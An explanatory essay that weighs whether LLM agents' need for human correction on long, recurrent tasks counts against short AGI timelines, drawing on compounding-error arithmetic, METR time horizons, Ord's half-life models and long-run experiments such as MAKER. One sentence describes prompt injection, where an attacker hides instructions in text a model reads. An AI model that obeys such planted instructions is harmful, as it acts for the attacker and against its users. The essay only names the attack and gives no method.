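# Does the need for human oversight in long LLM tasks count against short AGI timelines?

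## The argument and its terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people do. A "timeline" is a forecaster's estimate of when AGI will arrive, and a short timeline puts AGI, or the automation of AI research, within a few years of the forecast. Some observers object that AGI cannot be close because current AI systems commonly accumulate mistakes when they work for many steps on their own output, so people have to supervise, correct and restart them. Others answer that the length of task AI systems can finish alone has been growing exponentially.

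The systems in dispute run on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train an LLM to predict the next word in a passage of text. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that doing this well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. Today's models can also call on other programs for tasks they do poorly. An agent is an LLM that can take actions as well as answer questions. Engineers wrap the model in a scaffold, software that gives it tools and manages the loop in which it acts, receives the result and acts again. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, describes this set-up in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

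A recurrent task is one in which a model uses its own earlier output as input to later steps. An intervention is a human correction, redirection or restart during an agent's task. An external check is any signal from outside the model that shows whether a step was right, such as a test result, a measurement or a person's judgment. An intervention usually relies on an external check, but many external checks don't involve a person.

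*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank RAND, describes in some detail how it was written. LLMs drafted most of the prose from outlines by the lead researcher. Then, in dozens of exchanges, reviewers named a problem, a model proposed a revision and the reviewers judged it. The reviewers caught wrong publication years, misattributed quotations, papers that did not exist, outdated facts and points repeated across sections. The task was recurrent, because each draft fed the next one. The models served as drafting tools more than as free-running agents, but each demand for a revision was in effect an intervention. Looking up a citation in the original source was an external check, and software can do part of that work. The team used LLMs as well as unaided reading for its last pass over the references.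 The researchers themselves decided which topics were relevant and which recommendations mattered most.

### The argument in its original form

Alex Komoroske, co-founder and chief executive of the software company Common Tools, made a short version of the objection on 2 September 2025 in the raw weekly notes he keeps in a public Google document. Komoroske (2025), in *Bits and Bobs 9/2/25*, writes that LLMs still need "humans in the loop to get good recurrent results", and that this undermines the view that AGI is imminent.

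He argues that a model that is right 95 percent of the time and feeds on its own output will be working mostly with junk after 14 rounds. He says LLMs "decohere" unless something ties them to real-world results. Software can do this for simple things such as React components, the building blocks of many web pages, but he says anything even slightly complex has to be tried in the world so that somebody or something can observe the result. He grants that better models would help, but he expects each gain in quality to cost exponentially more.

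In the same issue he objects to arguments that rest on the phrase "once the LLM is perfectly good", because assuming perfection introduces an unnoticed infinity into the reasoning. This may explain why the prospect of better models does not impress him. His example, however, is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. Attackers adapt to each new defence, but ordinary mistakes in a long task do not come from an opponent, so this reason for pessimism does not apply to them.

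These are notes, and Komoroske leaves some steps unsaid. Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. Errors compound when a model works on its own output.
2. Only contact with the world outside the model stops the compounding.
3. Beyond simple cases, people supply that contact.
4. A system that depends on people in this way is not close to AGI.

Different evidence bears on each of them, and most of it is newer than the notes.

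Errors compound only if they go uncorrected. If a model notices a mistake and goes back, it loses some time but can still complete the task. Experiments on long runs test this directly, and measurements of task length test it less directly. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues at METR report that growth in the length of tasks models can complete seems to come mainly from greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use. They studied software tasks and stated this explanation tentatively. Still, the finding casts doubt on any calculation that treats every error as permanent.

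Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of LLMs, gives some support to Komoroske's claim that models need contact with the world. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), Marcus thinks that much of the recent progress in coding likely comes from code interpreters, verification and harnesses (another word for scaffolds), and less from larger models. If so, the models did need external checks, but engineers have been building those checks into the software, which weakens the claim that people must supply them. Marcus does not estimate how much of the progress came from these tools.

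The move from "the world" to "people" looks like the weakest part of Komoroske's version of the argument. An agent that orders stock for a shop and learns a week later that none of it sold has received an external check without anyone needing to review its reasoning. Wiblin (2026) describes a real cafe and shop where people are trying out this kind of arrangement, with AI managers dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

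In much ordinary work, though, people probably do supply the checks. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that most benchmarks use well-defined, self-contained and easily verified tasks, whereas workplace tasks depend on other tasks and other people, and their goals shift along the way. Colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether somebody did the job well, and then there is no test to automate. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it by algorithm. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam takes internal data from OpenAI and Google as evidence that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is widening. Wiblin counts the nature of the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved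 questions in AGI forecasting.

The remaining step is the inference that AGI must be far off because systems depend on human oversight. Human researchers need external checks too, and a chemist who never ran an experiment would also drift away from the truth. Needing contact with the world therefore cannot by itself disqualify a system from general intelligence, or it would disqualify people. Needing somebody else to arrange the check, read the result and decide what to do about it would count against the system.

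A system that needs people throughout a task might still bring AGI closer by speeding up AI research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) covers a METR review of internal data at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the gain probably came from the use of AI. Anthropic's researchers were using the models mainly as assistants. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, since Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. If the estimate is even roughly right, AI progress can speed up while the models still depend on people.

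### Three meanings of "long"

The two sides of the dispute do not always mean the same thing by a long task. A task can be long because it has many steps that each depend on the one before, because it would take a skilled person many hours, or because it keeps a machine running for many hours. Komoroske's claim about compounding refers to dependent steps. METR's time horizon is based on human hours. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent. METR warns readers not to mistake it for the time an agent can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

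A search that Komoroske describes in the same notes shows how much the meanings can differ. He half remembered an open-source project that was on a list of a few hundred, so he pasted the list into ChatGPT 5 Pro and asked which one it was. The model looked up hundreds of projects and found it. If the list had 300 entries and a person needed three minutes for each, the search would take 15 hours of human work. The model presumably ran for far less time, since Komoroske says it routinely takes dozens of minutes to answer. The chain of dependent steps was very short, because the result for one project did not affect the look-up of the next. At an error rate of 5 percent, the model would misjudge about 15 entries, but those errors would not affect the other 285.

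METR would not call this a 15-hour task. Its tasks are coherent units of work that nobody can trivially split up. It counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and it treats a search for specific details in ten million words of text the same way. METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Fifteen hours of debugging would involve a long chain of dependent steps, so a false belief formed in the second hour could ruin work done in the ninth.

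Within METR's set of tasks, then, those that take humans longer probably also involve more dependent steps. But the number of steps per human hour is not fixed. METR notes that agents often write code in one go that a person would write by trial and error. The number of steps thus depends on the agent as well as the task, and an agent that takes fewer steps has fewer chances to go wrong. Using an error rate per step to make a forecast about hours of work requires an assumption about how many steps an hour contains.

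### "Not here" and "not near"

People often confuse the claim that AGI does not exist yet with the claim that it will not exist within a few years. The need for human correction in September 2025 is good evidence about the systems of that time, but it does not show how fast that need is changing. Two forecasters could agree on every intervention that agents needed that month and still differ by decades in their timelines, because one expects the need to halve every few months and the other expects the remaining interventions to be the hardest to eliminate.

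Komoroske's one remark about the rate of progress is that quality rises logarithmically while cost rises exponentially. He needs this remark to get from the claim that AGI is not here to the claim that it is not near, but he gives no data for it. He also doesn't define "AGI" or give a date for "imminent", so it will be hard to judge later whether he was right.

Sarma and colleagues had a similar experience with LLMs but drew a different lesson. In late 2025, their workflow needed sustained human orchestration, and they considered human fact-checking essential because of the models' limits. But they thought later versions of the method would likely automate significant portions of the process. That prediction may be wrong, but nothing in their record of corrections contradicts it.

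### What the definition of AGI changes

People disagree even about whether AGI already exists. In September 2026 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there" after the company released its GPT-6 Astra model. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold. More evidence about what models do will not necessarily settle such disputes. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the 2023 argument over whether an early frontier model showed "sparks" of AGI, in which people largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed on whether it counted.

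The table compares several definitions with the need for human correction. The first is from Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president whom Musser interviewed. The rest follow Sarma and colleagues' survey of definitions. TED-AI, short for Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is a term that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses in its models.

| What has to exist | What a continuing need for human correction implies |
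|---|---|
| A model whose grasp of language lets people ask it for an open-ended range of things | Nothing. Supervised chatbots met this standard years ago |
| The cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult | Something, if the corrections make up for a weak faculty such as memory |
| AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level | It depends on whether checking counts as part of the work |
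| TED-AI: AI that matches the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks | Not here, if the corrections are ones that such a professional would not need |
| AI that automates all or nearly all of AI research and development | Not here, though partial automation may already be speeding things up |
| Transformative AI: AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did | Little. Closely supervised systems might in principle do this |

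The standard of a well-educated adult comes from *A Definition of AGI* (2025), in which Hendrycks and colleagues stress that they mean human-level AI, not economically valuable AI. They divide intelligence into ten domains and score models on each. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored 57 percent overall, with a critical deficit in long-term memory. Such a deficit plausibly impairs long runs, so on this definition the memory score is more direct evidence than the record of interventions, which is a symptom of the deficit.

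Forecast dates depend heavily on wording. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median year for a 50 percent chance of "high-level machine intelligence" was 2047, while the median for "full automation of labor" was 2116. Sarma and colleagues also give two different descriptions of high-level machine intelligence. In their summary, it means machines that outperform humans at every task, but in a later chapter it means systems that carry out most professions as well as a typical human.

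Their report also distinguishes between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably affects society. Most computer scientists forecast the first of these. Interventions in offices happen after deployment, and a firm may keep people overseeing a model for reasons unrelated to what it can do. Interventions are therefore evidence about capability only where the person corrected something the agent could not have fixed itself.

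AGI here means AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people do. This definition falls near the top of the five-level scale of generality in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), where a fully general system can do the full range of human cognitive tasks. Those tasks include finding and fixing one's own mistakes, so a system that needs a person's help to do this, on work where a competent person could manage alone, falls short of AGI almost by definition. The open question for short timelines is how long that shortfall will last. A timeline for automating AI research may not require AI to overcome it in every other field first.

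## How errors compound over many steps

Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, and that its errors are independent, so a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. The probabilities then multiply, so the chance of getting n steps in a row right is p to the power n. At 95 percent per step, the chance of an error-free run is 49 percent after 14 steps and 1 percent after 90.

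Komoroske's claim about 14 rounds rests on this calculation, and in *Bits and Bobs* (2025) he adds that after 90 rounds, all of the input is junk. His arithmetic is right, but it gives the chance that a run contains at least one mistake, not the share of the work that is wrong. Mistakes in unconnected steps, like those in his search through a list of projects, don't spread. The work becomes pure junk only if one mistake spoils everything after it.

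The chance that a run of n steps stays free of errors is pⁿ, which falls to half when n = ln 0.5 / ln p. We can call this value of n the half-length.

| Accuracy per step | Clean after 14 steps | Clean after 90 steps | Half-length in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 49% | 1% | about 14 |
| 99% | 87% | 40% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 91% | about 693 |

### What a gain in accuracy buys

For small error rates, the half-length is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate about doubles the half-length. A four-point gain in accuracy, from 95 to 99 percent, cuts errors to a fifth and makes the half-length about five times longer. A gain of less than one point, from 99 to 99.9 percent, makes it about ten times longer.

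Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this relationship to answer people who see AI progress slowing down. For the half-length to keep doubling, from 1 step to 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, the accuracy of each step has to rise from 50 percent to roughly 71, 84, 92, 96, 98 and 99 percent. Tests of single steps would show progress almost stopping, even though the half-length was doubling each time. Sinha and colleagues offer this as an illustration, since it assumes constant accuracy and no self-correction, and accuracy did not stay constant in their own experiments.

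Komoroske objected that such gains cost exponentially more. Suppose he is right, and each tenfold cut in the error rate (each extra "nine" of accuracy) multiplies the cost of developing a model by a fixed factor. Each nine also makes the half-length ten times longer, so the cost grows as a power of the half-length, which is much slower than exponential growth. If the factor is ten, doubling the half-length doubles the cost. If it is a thousand, doubling the half-length multiplies the cost by eight, and developers might well run out of money before they reached very long tasks. The objection therefore depends on the size of the factor, and it would be much stronger if the factor grew with each nine.

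Making an agent cheaper to run helps much less on long tasks than making it more accurate. Someone who can recognise a successful run can keep trying, but a task ten half-lengths long (a half-length being the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time) takes about 1,024 attempts on average. Halving the price of an attempt halves the total cost, while doubling the half-length cuts the number of attempts to 32. *Agent economics*, a rough estimate posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that an agent's half-length, which it calls a half-life, is the only parameter that matters much. It also argues that increasing it requires a breakthrough in continual learning, which some people expect to take 5 to 20 years. The arithmetic doesn't support that second claim, because any way of reducing unrepaired errors would increase the half-length.

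### LeCun's "doomed" argument

Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that compounding error was a general problem for LLMs well before Komoroske's notes. LLMs are autoregressive, meaning they produce one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. The Japanese web page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces posts LeCun wrote after a 2023 debate at New York University. If each token has probability e of leaving the tree of correct answers, he writes, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1−e)^n. He says that training can reduce e but cannot remove the problem, and that the solution is to stop making LLMs autoregressive.

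LeCun (2024) put it more bluntly on a slide in a Harvard talk: "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed." He was still making that claim at a seminar on 10 September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

Miranda (2026) applies the formula to text in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*. The half-length is about 70 tokens at an error rate of 1 percent per token, and about 700 at 0.1 percent. Chatbots regularly write sound pages of prose, each several hundred tokens long, so either fatal errors are much rarer than 1 percent per token, or most errors aren't fatal.

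LeCun knew that the formula was a simplification. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, he called independence "a very strong assumption". Fridman asked whether the training data, which should mostly be true, might pull a model back towards the truth. LeCun answered that developers can train a model to handle perhaps 80 percent of what people ask, but that training covers only a tiny part of all possible prompts and the model will produce nonsense on the rest. This is a different argument, about how often prompts fall outside the training data, which could ruin a one-line answer as easily as a long one.

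The replies in *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, mostly dispute that errors can only accumulate. A model that writes out its reasoning can notice and correct a wrong answer, so its probability of being wrong can fall as the text gets longer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attributes this reply to the writer Gwern. Another commenter pointed out that evolution and science also build each step on earlier ones, but natural selection and experiment correct their errors. This point answers LeCun's argument but somewhat supports Komoroske's, because natural selection and experiment are both external checks.

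One commenter defended a more careful version of LeCun's argument, saying that as a model's text gets longer, it drifts away from the human writing the model learned from, leaving the model with fewer examples of how to continue correctly. Programs trained to imitate an expert's actions have the same problem once a small mistake puts them in a situation the expert never faced. An opponent replied that a long text can still make sense even if it is very unlikely to match human writing word for word.

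One prediction from the discussion was that a model's grammar would probably never break down, because the internet is full of small grammatical slips followed by correct text. Models would have the most trouble with writing in which people don't show their thinking, so scientific papers should be much harder than forum posts. If this is right, a model's ability to correct its errors depends partly on whether its training data shows people correcting theirs.

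Miranda accepts the algebra but questions the error model. He asks whether LLMs paired with a verifier, such as software that checks each line of a mathematical proof, really behave as if errors were independent and permanent. The way the problem is defined can settle the answer in advance. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) states the "snowballing" criticism formally for a case with only one correct response. Any departure from that response is then a failure by definition, whereas most real tasks allow many acceptable routes.

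### Relaxing the assumptions

The formula holds if errors are independent, the error rate is constant, every error makes the task fail, and errors are never corrected. When these assumptions are false, the model usually does better than the formula predicts, but not always.

Errors may cluster in certain runs. Suppose half of all runs go perfectly and the other half have a 10 percent error rate at each step. Average accuracy per step is 95 percent, and about half of the runs are clean after 90 steps. If every step in every run independently had a 5 percent chance of error, only about 1 percent would be clean. With clustered errors, a supervisor would do best to spot the bad runs early and leave the others alone.

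The error rate may also vary between steps. *Beyond Exponential Decay* proposes that only a small share of tokens, called key tokens, carry much risk of error. In a text of 1,000 tokens, suppose 20 key tokens have a 1 percent error rate each and the rest have a rate of 0.001 percent. The chance that the whole text is right is then about 81 percent, compared with about 1 in 23,000 if all 1,000 tokens had a 1 percent error rate. But the chance of success still declines exponentially with length, only more slowly, unless key tokens become rarer as the text goes on.

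Errors may also make later errors more likely, an effect that Sinha and colleagues observed in some models and call self-conditioning. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple approximation in which the error rate at step t is the starting rate times (1+c)^(t−1), where c measures how strongly earlier errors affect later steps. With a starting rate of 1 percent and c at 0.05, the rate reaches about 11 percent by step 50. The approximation fails with these values from around step 96, when the probability exceeds one, and nobody has fitted its parameters to data.

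Self-conditioning does not change the chance of a flawless run, because it begins only after an error. It therefore makes no difference if every error is fatal, but it makes recovery harder when a run can survive errors.

Many errors don't cause a task to fail. A clumsy variable name, for example, doesn't stop a program from working. If only one error in five does lasting damage, a 5 percent error rate per step amounts to a 1 percent rate of damaging errors, and the chance of avoiding them all falls to half after about 69 steps instead of 14.

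Checking each step helps more, and a fairly ordinary check can lengthen runs about tenfold without any improvement in the model. Suppose the check catches 90 percent of errors and the model fixes those before moving on. A 5 percent error rate then falls to 0.5 percent, and the half-length rises from 14 steps to about 138. If the model is just as likely to make an error when it redoes a step, and the redone step gets the same check, the half-length is about 132. This requires one check per step and redoing roughly one step in twenty.

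Some mistakes only come to light later, so repair after the fact matters too. Miranda suggests a model in which a run is either on track or off track. At each step, a share e of the on-track runs go off track, and somebody or something repairs a share r of the off-track ones. The off-track share stops changing at e/(e+r), when as many runs go off track as recover. With e at 0.05 and r at 0.45, it rises from zero to 5 percent after one step, 7.5 percent after two and 8.75 percent after three, and it levels off at 10 percent however long the runs are.

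The share of states that end up bad depends on the ratio of repairs to errors. If r is also 0.05, half of them do. If r is 0.01, 83 percent do. If r is zero, which is Komoroske's case, all of them eventually go bad.

The equation is the same whether a person, a test suite or the model itself makes the repairs. If people account for most of the repair rate r, removing them could raise the share of bad work from 10 percent to 50 percent or more, even if the model makes no more mistakes per step. Judging whether a model can work alone therefore requires knowing its own repair rate as well as its error rate.

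Some of an agent's errors cannot be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file or sending money to the wrong account. The original formula still applies to these errors, but with a smaller error rate. If 5 percent of steps produce an error and one error in a hundred is irreversible, the chance of avoiding every irreversible error falls to half after about 1,386 steps.

### When the checker shares the mistake

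The calculation for checking is based on a check that catches 90 percent of errors, whatever their cause. That is plausible for a compiler or a measurement, but less plausible when a model checks its own work, because the false information that led to an error may also lead the model to miss it.

Suppose half of the errors come from such beliefs, and the checker misses all of these but catches 90 percent of the rest. The error rate then falls from 5 percent to 2.75 percent, and the half-length rises only to about 25 steps, compared with 138 if the checker caught 90 percent of all errors. Adding more checks of the same kind helps very little, because they miss the same half of the errors, and no number of them can raise the half-length above about 27 steps. Three fully independent checks that each miss 10 percent of errors would together miss one in a thousand, which would raise the half-length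 to nearly 14,000 steps.

Some indirect evidence suggests that a model's errors repeat. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites a finding about METR's data, in which each model attempts many of the tasks several times. In 83 percent of these sets, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60 percent expected if the attempts were independent. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting, in which a model answers several times and the most common answer is used, extended runs only marginally. Neither result measures how well a model checks its own work, but both suggest that asking the same model again gives less new information than asking an independent source. This is an argument for checks from outside the model, though not necessarily from people.

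### A half-life for agents

The formula measures task length in steps, while METR's time horizons measure it in human hours. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Oxford researcher Toby Ord connects the two using the simplest model from survival analysis, the study of how long things last before they fail. He assumed that an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work in a task. This chance is called the hazard rate. If it is constant, the success rate falls exponentially with task length, and the 50 percent time horizon is the agent's half-life.

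An agent with a half-life of one working day has a 50 percent chance of completing Monday's work but only a 25 percent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. So an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two days' work by running for longer. Its chance of success depends only on the total time the work would take a human, however the work is divided into steps.

Ord fitted exponential curves to METR's published results for six agents on its suite of 170 tasks. METR had fitted log-logistic curves, which have two adjustable parameters. Ord's curve has only one parameter, and he judged that it fitted about as well overall, better for some agents and worse for others. He made no formal statistical comparison and called his results merely suggestive.

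The model also predicts that the 50 percent horizon should be 3.1 times as long as the 80 percent horizon (ln 0.5 / ln 0.8). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured 59 minutes at 50 percent and 15 minutes at 80 percent, a ratio of about four, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports 50 percent horizons that are generally four to six times as long as the 80 percent ones, so the model seems to overestimate the 80 percent horizon somewhat.

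Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon a great deal. On Ord's model, the 99 percent horizon is about one seventieth of the 50 percent horizon, and the 99.9 percent horizon about one seven-hundredth. With horizons doubling every seven months, as METR then estimated, he calculated that agents would reach 99 percent success on tasks of a given length about four years after they reached 50 percent. Each further nine, such as going from 99 to 99.9 percent, would take another two years. Faster doubling would shorten these delays in proportion, but they could still keep oversight necessary after agents achieve impressive results at 50 percent.

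Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to do better. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant hazard rate, they would have completed about 6 percent of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20 percent. They may have been better at correcting their mistakes, or the data may have combined results from people of different ability.

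The exponential fit is limited evidence about whether agents recover from errors, because an agent that catches a constant 90 percent of its errors also produces an exponential curve, with a longer half-life. The same caution applies to *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), which compares three shapes of decline across 36 combinations of model and task. The geometric shape, p to the power n, fitted best in 28 of them. In the others, accuracy fell off at a threshold, with strong models staying nearly perfect up to some critical length. The curves reflect only the errors that went uncorrected, so we can't tell from them how many others the agent fixed along the way.

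In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped his assumption that the hazard is constant. A newer analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, whose extra parameter, k, lets the hazard change during a task. The hazard is constant when k is 1 and falls over time when k is below 1. The estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and were about 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6, an agent succeeds about 20 percent of the time on tasks four times as long as its 50 percent horizon, compared with 6 percent in Ord's original model. But its 80 percent horizon is 6.6 times shorter than its 50 percent horizon, and its 99 percent horizon is more than a thousand times shorter. A log-logistic curve fits slightly better and gives a 99 percent horizon 20 times longer than the Weibull curve's, and Ord calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain".

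Zhao shows that the falling hazard in METR's curves can't establish that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it gets through the early part of a long task. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, agents will fail the hard ones early in the curve, leaving the easier ones. The overall hazard then falls even if it is constant within every task. Zhao simulated data of this kind, with a true k of 1, and the usual fit gave 0.53. Ord had raised the same possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

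Zhao gets around this by using repeated attempts at the same task. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task should be as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task, even when tasks differ in difficulty. In an older release of METR's data, all five leading models succeeded on both attempts at the shorter task more often than a constant hazard would predict, which suggests that the hazard rises during a task. In a newer release, the result held for three of the five leading models on which Zhao could run the stricter version of the test, and it disappeared when the analysis used only tasks whose human completion times came from actual attempts. Zhao found no evidence of a falling hazard in either release.

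Even a firm result would have two possible explanations. Errors might compound within the task, or tasks that take people longer might be disproportionately hard for agents from the start. Zhao concludes that distinguishing between these explanations will require experiments that run the same task at several lengths.

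## What experiments on long runs have found

The compounding formula assumes that the error rate per step stays the same throughout a run. Sinha and colleagues tested this in experiments first published in September 2025. To separate a model's ability to carry out a long plan from its ability to make one, they gave each model the plan and every fact it needed, so only execution could go wrong.

### Keeping a running total

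The task is to keep a running total that starts at zero. The model first receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter English words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn the experimenters name a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to the total and reports the result. If the total is 40 and the next word is worth −12, the model should report 28.

Sinha and colleagues gave this task to open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, ranging in size from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But within 15 turns, the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 percent would have taken about 69 turns to reach that point. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller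 ones, even though the task needs no knowledge beyond the dictionary.

The models stayed nearly perfect over long runs when the experimenters tested look-ups alone and additions alone, but struggled when they had to maintain a total while also looking things up. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), an October follow-up on Qwen3 models of the same sizes, found that a simple counter stayed accurate where the running total had failed. The model wrote the counter down at every step and added one to it, which is less work than a look-up followed by a two-digit addition. The blocks of text inserted in that experiment still damaged the counter far more than they damaged the processing of individual steps.

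### Long context or earlier mistakes?

In the running-total experiment, accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model updated its own previous total correctly, even when that total was already wrong. The decline therefore had to have a cause other than old mistakes being counted again on later turns.

The decline in accuracy had two possible causes. A model's context, meaning all the text it is given, grows with every turn, and models often do worse with long contexts. Mistakes in that text might also make further mistakes more likely, an effect called self-conditioning. To separate the two, the experimenters rewrote the chat history. In one version every earlier answer was correct, so any decline that remained at turn 100 had to come from length. In other versions they inserted wrong answers at rates they chose. Accuracy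 at turn 100 was somewhat below its starting level even with an error-free history, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, so both causes contributed.

Much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors, but they still got worse as the experimenters added errors to it. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because LLMs are trained to continue text in the most likely way, so a history full of wrong answers may lead a model to produce more of them.

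The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with "thinking" switched on, which write out their reasoning before each answer. At turn 100, they were as accurate with a history of entirely wrong answers as with an error-free one. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Thinking models are trained with reinforcement learning to get tasks right, which may weaken the habit of continuing a pattern. The set-up also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn largely afresh. The written reasoning showed no sign that the models referred back to their earlier answers.

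Asking models to check their earlier work helped much less. The Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checking used up their context and their accuracy later collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and they sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check. Deleting old turns from the context worked better. This suits the task because the model needs only the latest total and the next word, whereas a programmer needs to remember more than the last few minutes of work.

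Thinking models also managed far more steps in one go. Sinha and colleagues gave each model a whole list of words at once and measured the longest list it could add up with at least 80 percent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without written reasoning, even very large models could not get past six. If GPT-5's errors were independent and equally likely at every step, its result would mean roughly one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. However, a model could in theory add up a list in parallel, so these steps may not all depend on one another. The team therefore repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, which are harder to do in parallel, and reasoning again made a large difference.

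It is less certain whether self-conditioning matters outside the laboratory. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs on three agent benchmarks that are more realistic, and judged that something similar happened in about 20 percent of the failures on GAIA, 33 percent on WebShop and 48 percent on ALFWorld. They admit that deciding which steps were correct is subjective in these tasks. They also left out runs where an agent made a mistake and recovered, because they looked only at failures.

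These models all came out in 2025 or earlier, but newer ones still do worse on longer chains in at least one demanding setting. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), released in October, models write code for 3D worlds in which each event has to set off the next. On one group of tasks, the score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 dropped sharply at around five stages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra declined more gradually, as did Fable 5.1 inside the Claude Code scaffold, but at 13 stages both scored only about a fifth of what they had scored on short chains. Astra lost the least and stayed fairly stable inside another scaffold, Codex CLI, which shows that the scaffold matters. A world with 13 linked events may also be harder to design, so the decline may not be due only to accumulating error.

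### A million steps without a mistake

Two months after the running-total paper, a group led by Cognizant's AI lab showed that a much weaker model than GPT-5 could complete far more steps (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). They used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, leading models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks but failed almost completely as more were added.

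The system, called MAKER, uses a separate model call for each move. Each call receives the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, but not the long history of the run. It returns one move and the resulting position, and MAKER passes both to the next call.

For each move the system asks for several answers and continues until one of them is three votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and there is only one competing wrong answer, then the right answer wins a contest with a lead of k votes with probability

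1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If a model gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time, about the rate the researchers measured for short answers, a million correct moves in a row would be practically impossible without voting. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises the chance of finishing without an error to about 35 percent, and a lead of three raises it to about 99.9 percent. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need only slightly more votes per step.

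MAKER's third component is a filter that discards badly formatted answers and answers longer than 750 tokens, because the researchers had noticed that rambling answers were often wrong. Using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering, the system completed the puzzle without a wrong move.

Voting works only if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 positions, no position produced an error both times. In the full run, however, some positions produced repeated errors more often than chance would predict, and one took 18 rounds of voting to settle. The filter reduced these repeated errors, which mattered more than its small effect on average accuracy. Voting barely helped on the running total, perhaps because each vote came from a model reading its whole history, while each vote in MAKER was made without that history.

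The result is strong evidence that a small error rate need not make a long task fail. MAKER used no tests or measurements to correct itself during the run, and repeated answers from one model were enough. But people had already planned the task by supplying the strategy and deciding what counted as a single step. They also knew the right answer to every step when they estimated the error rate and chose the model. Meyerson and colleagues say they tested execution and did not address how a system might find a good way to divide a task.

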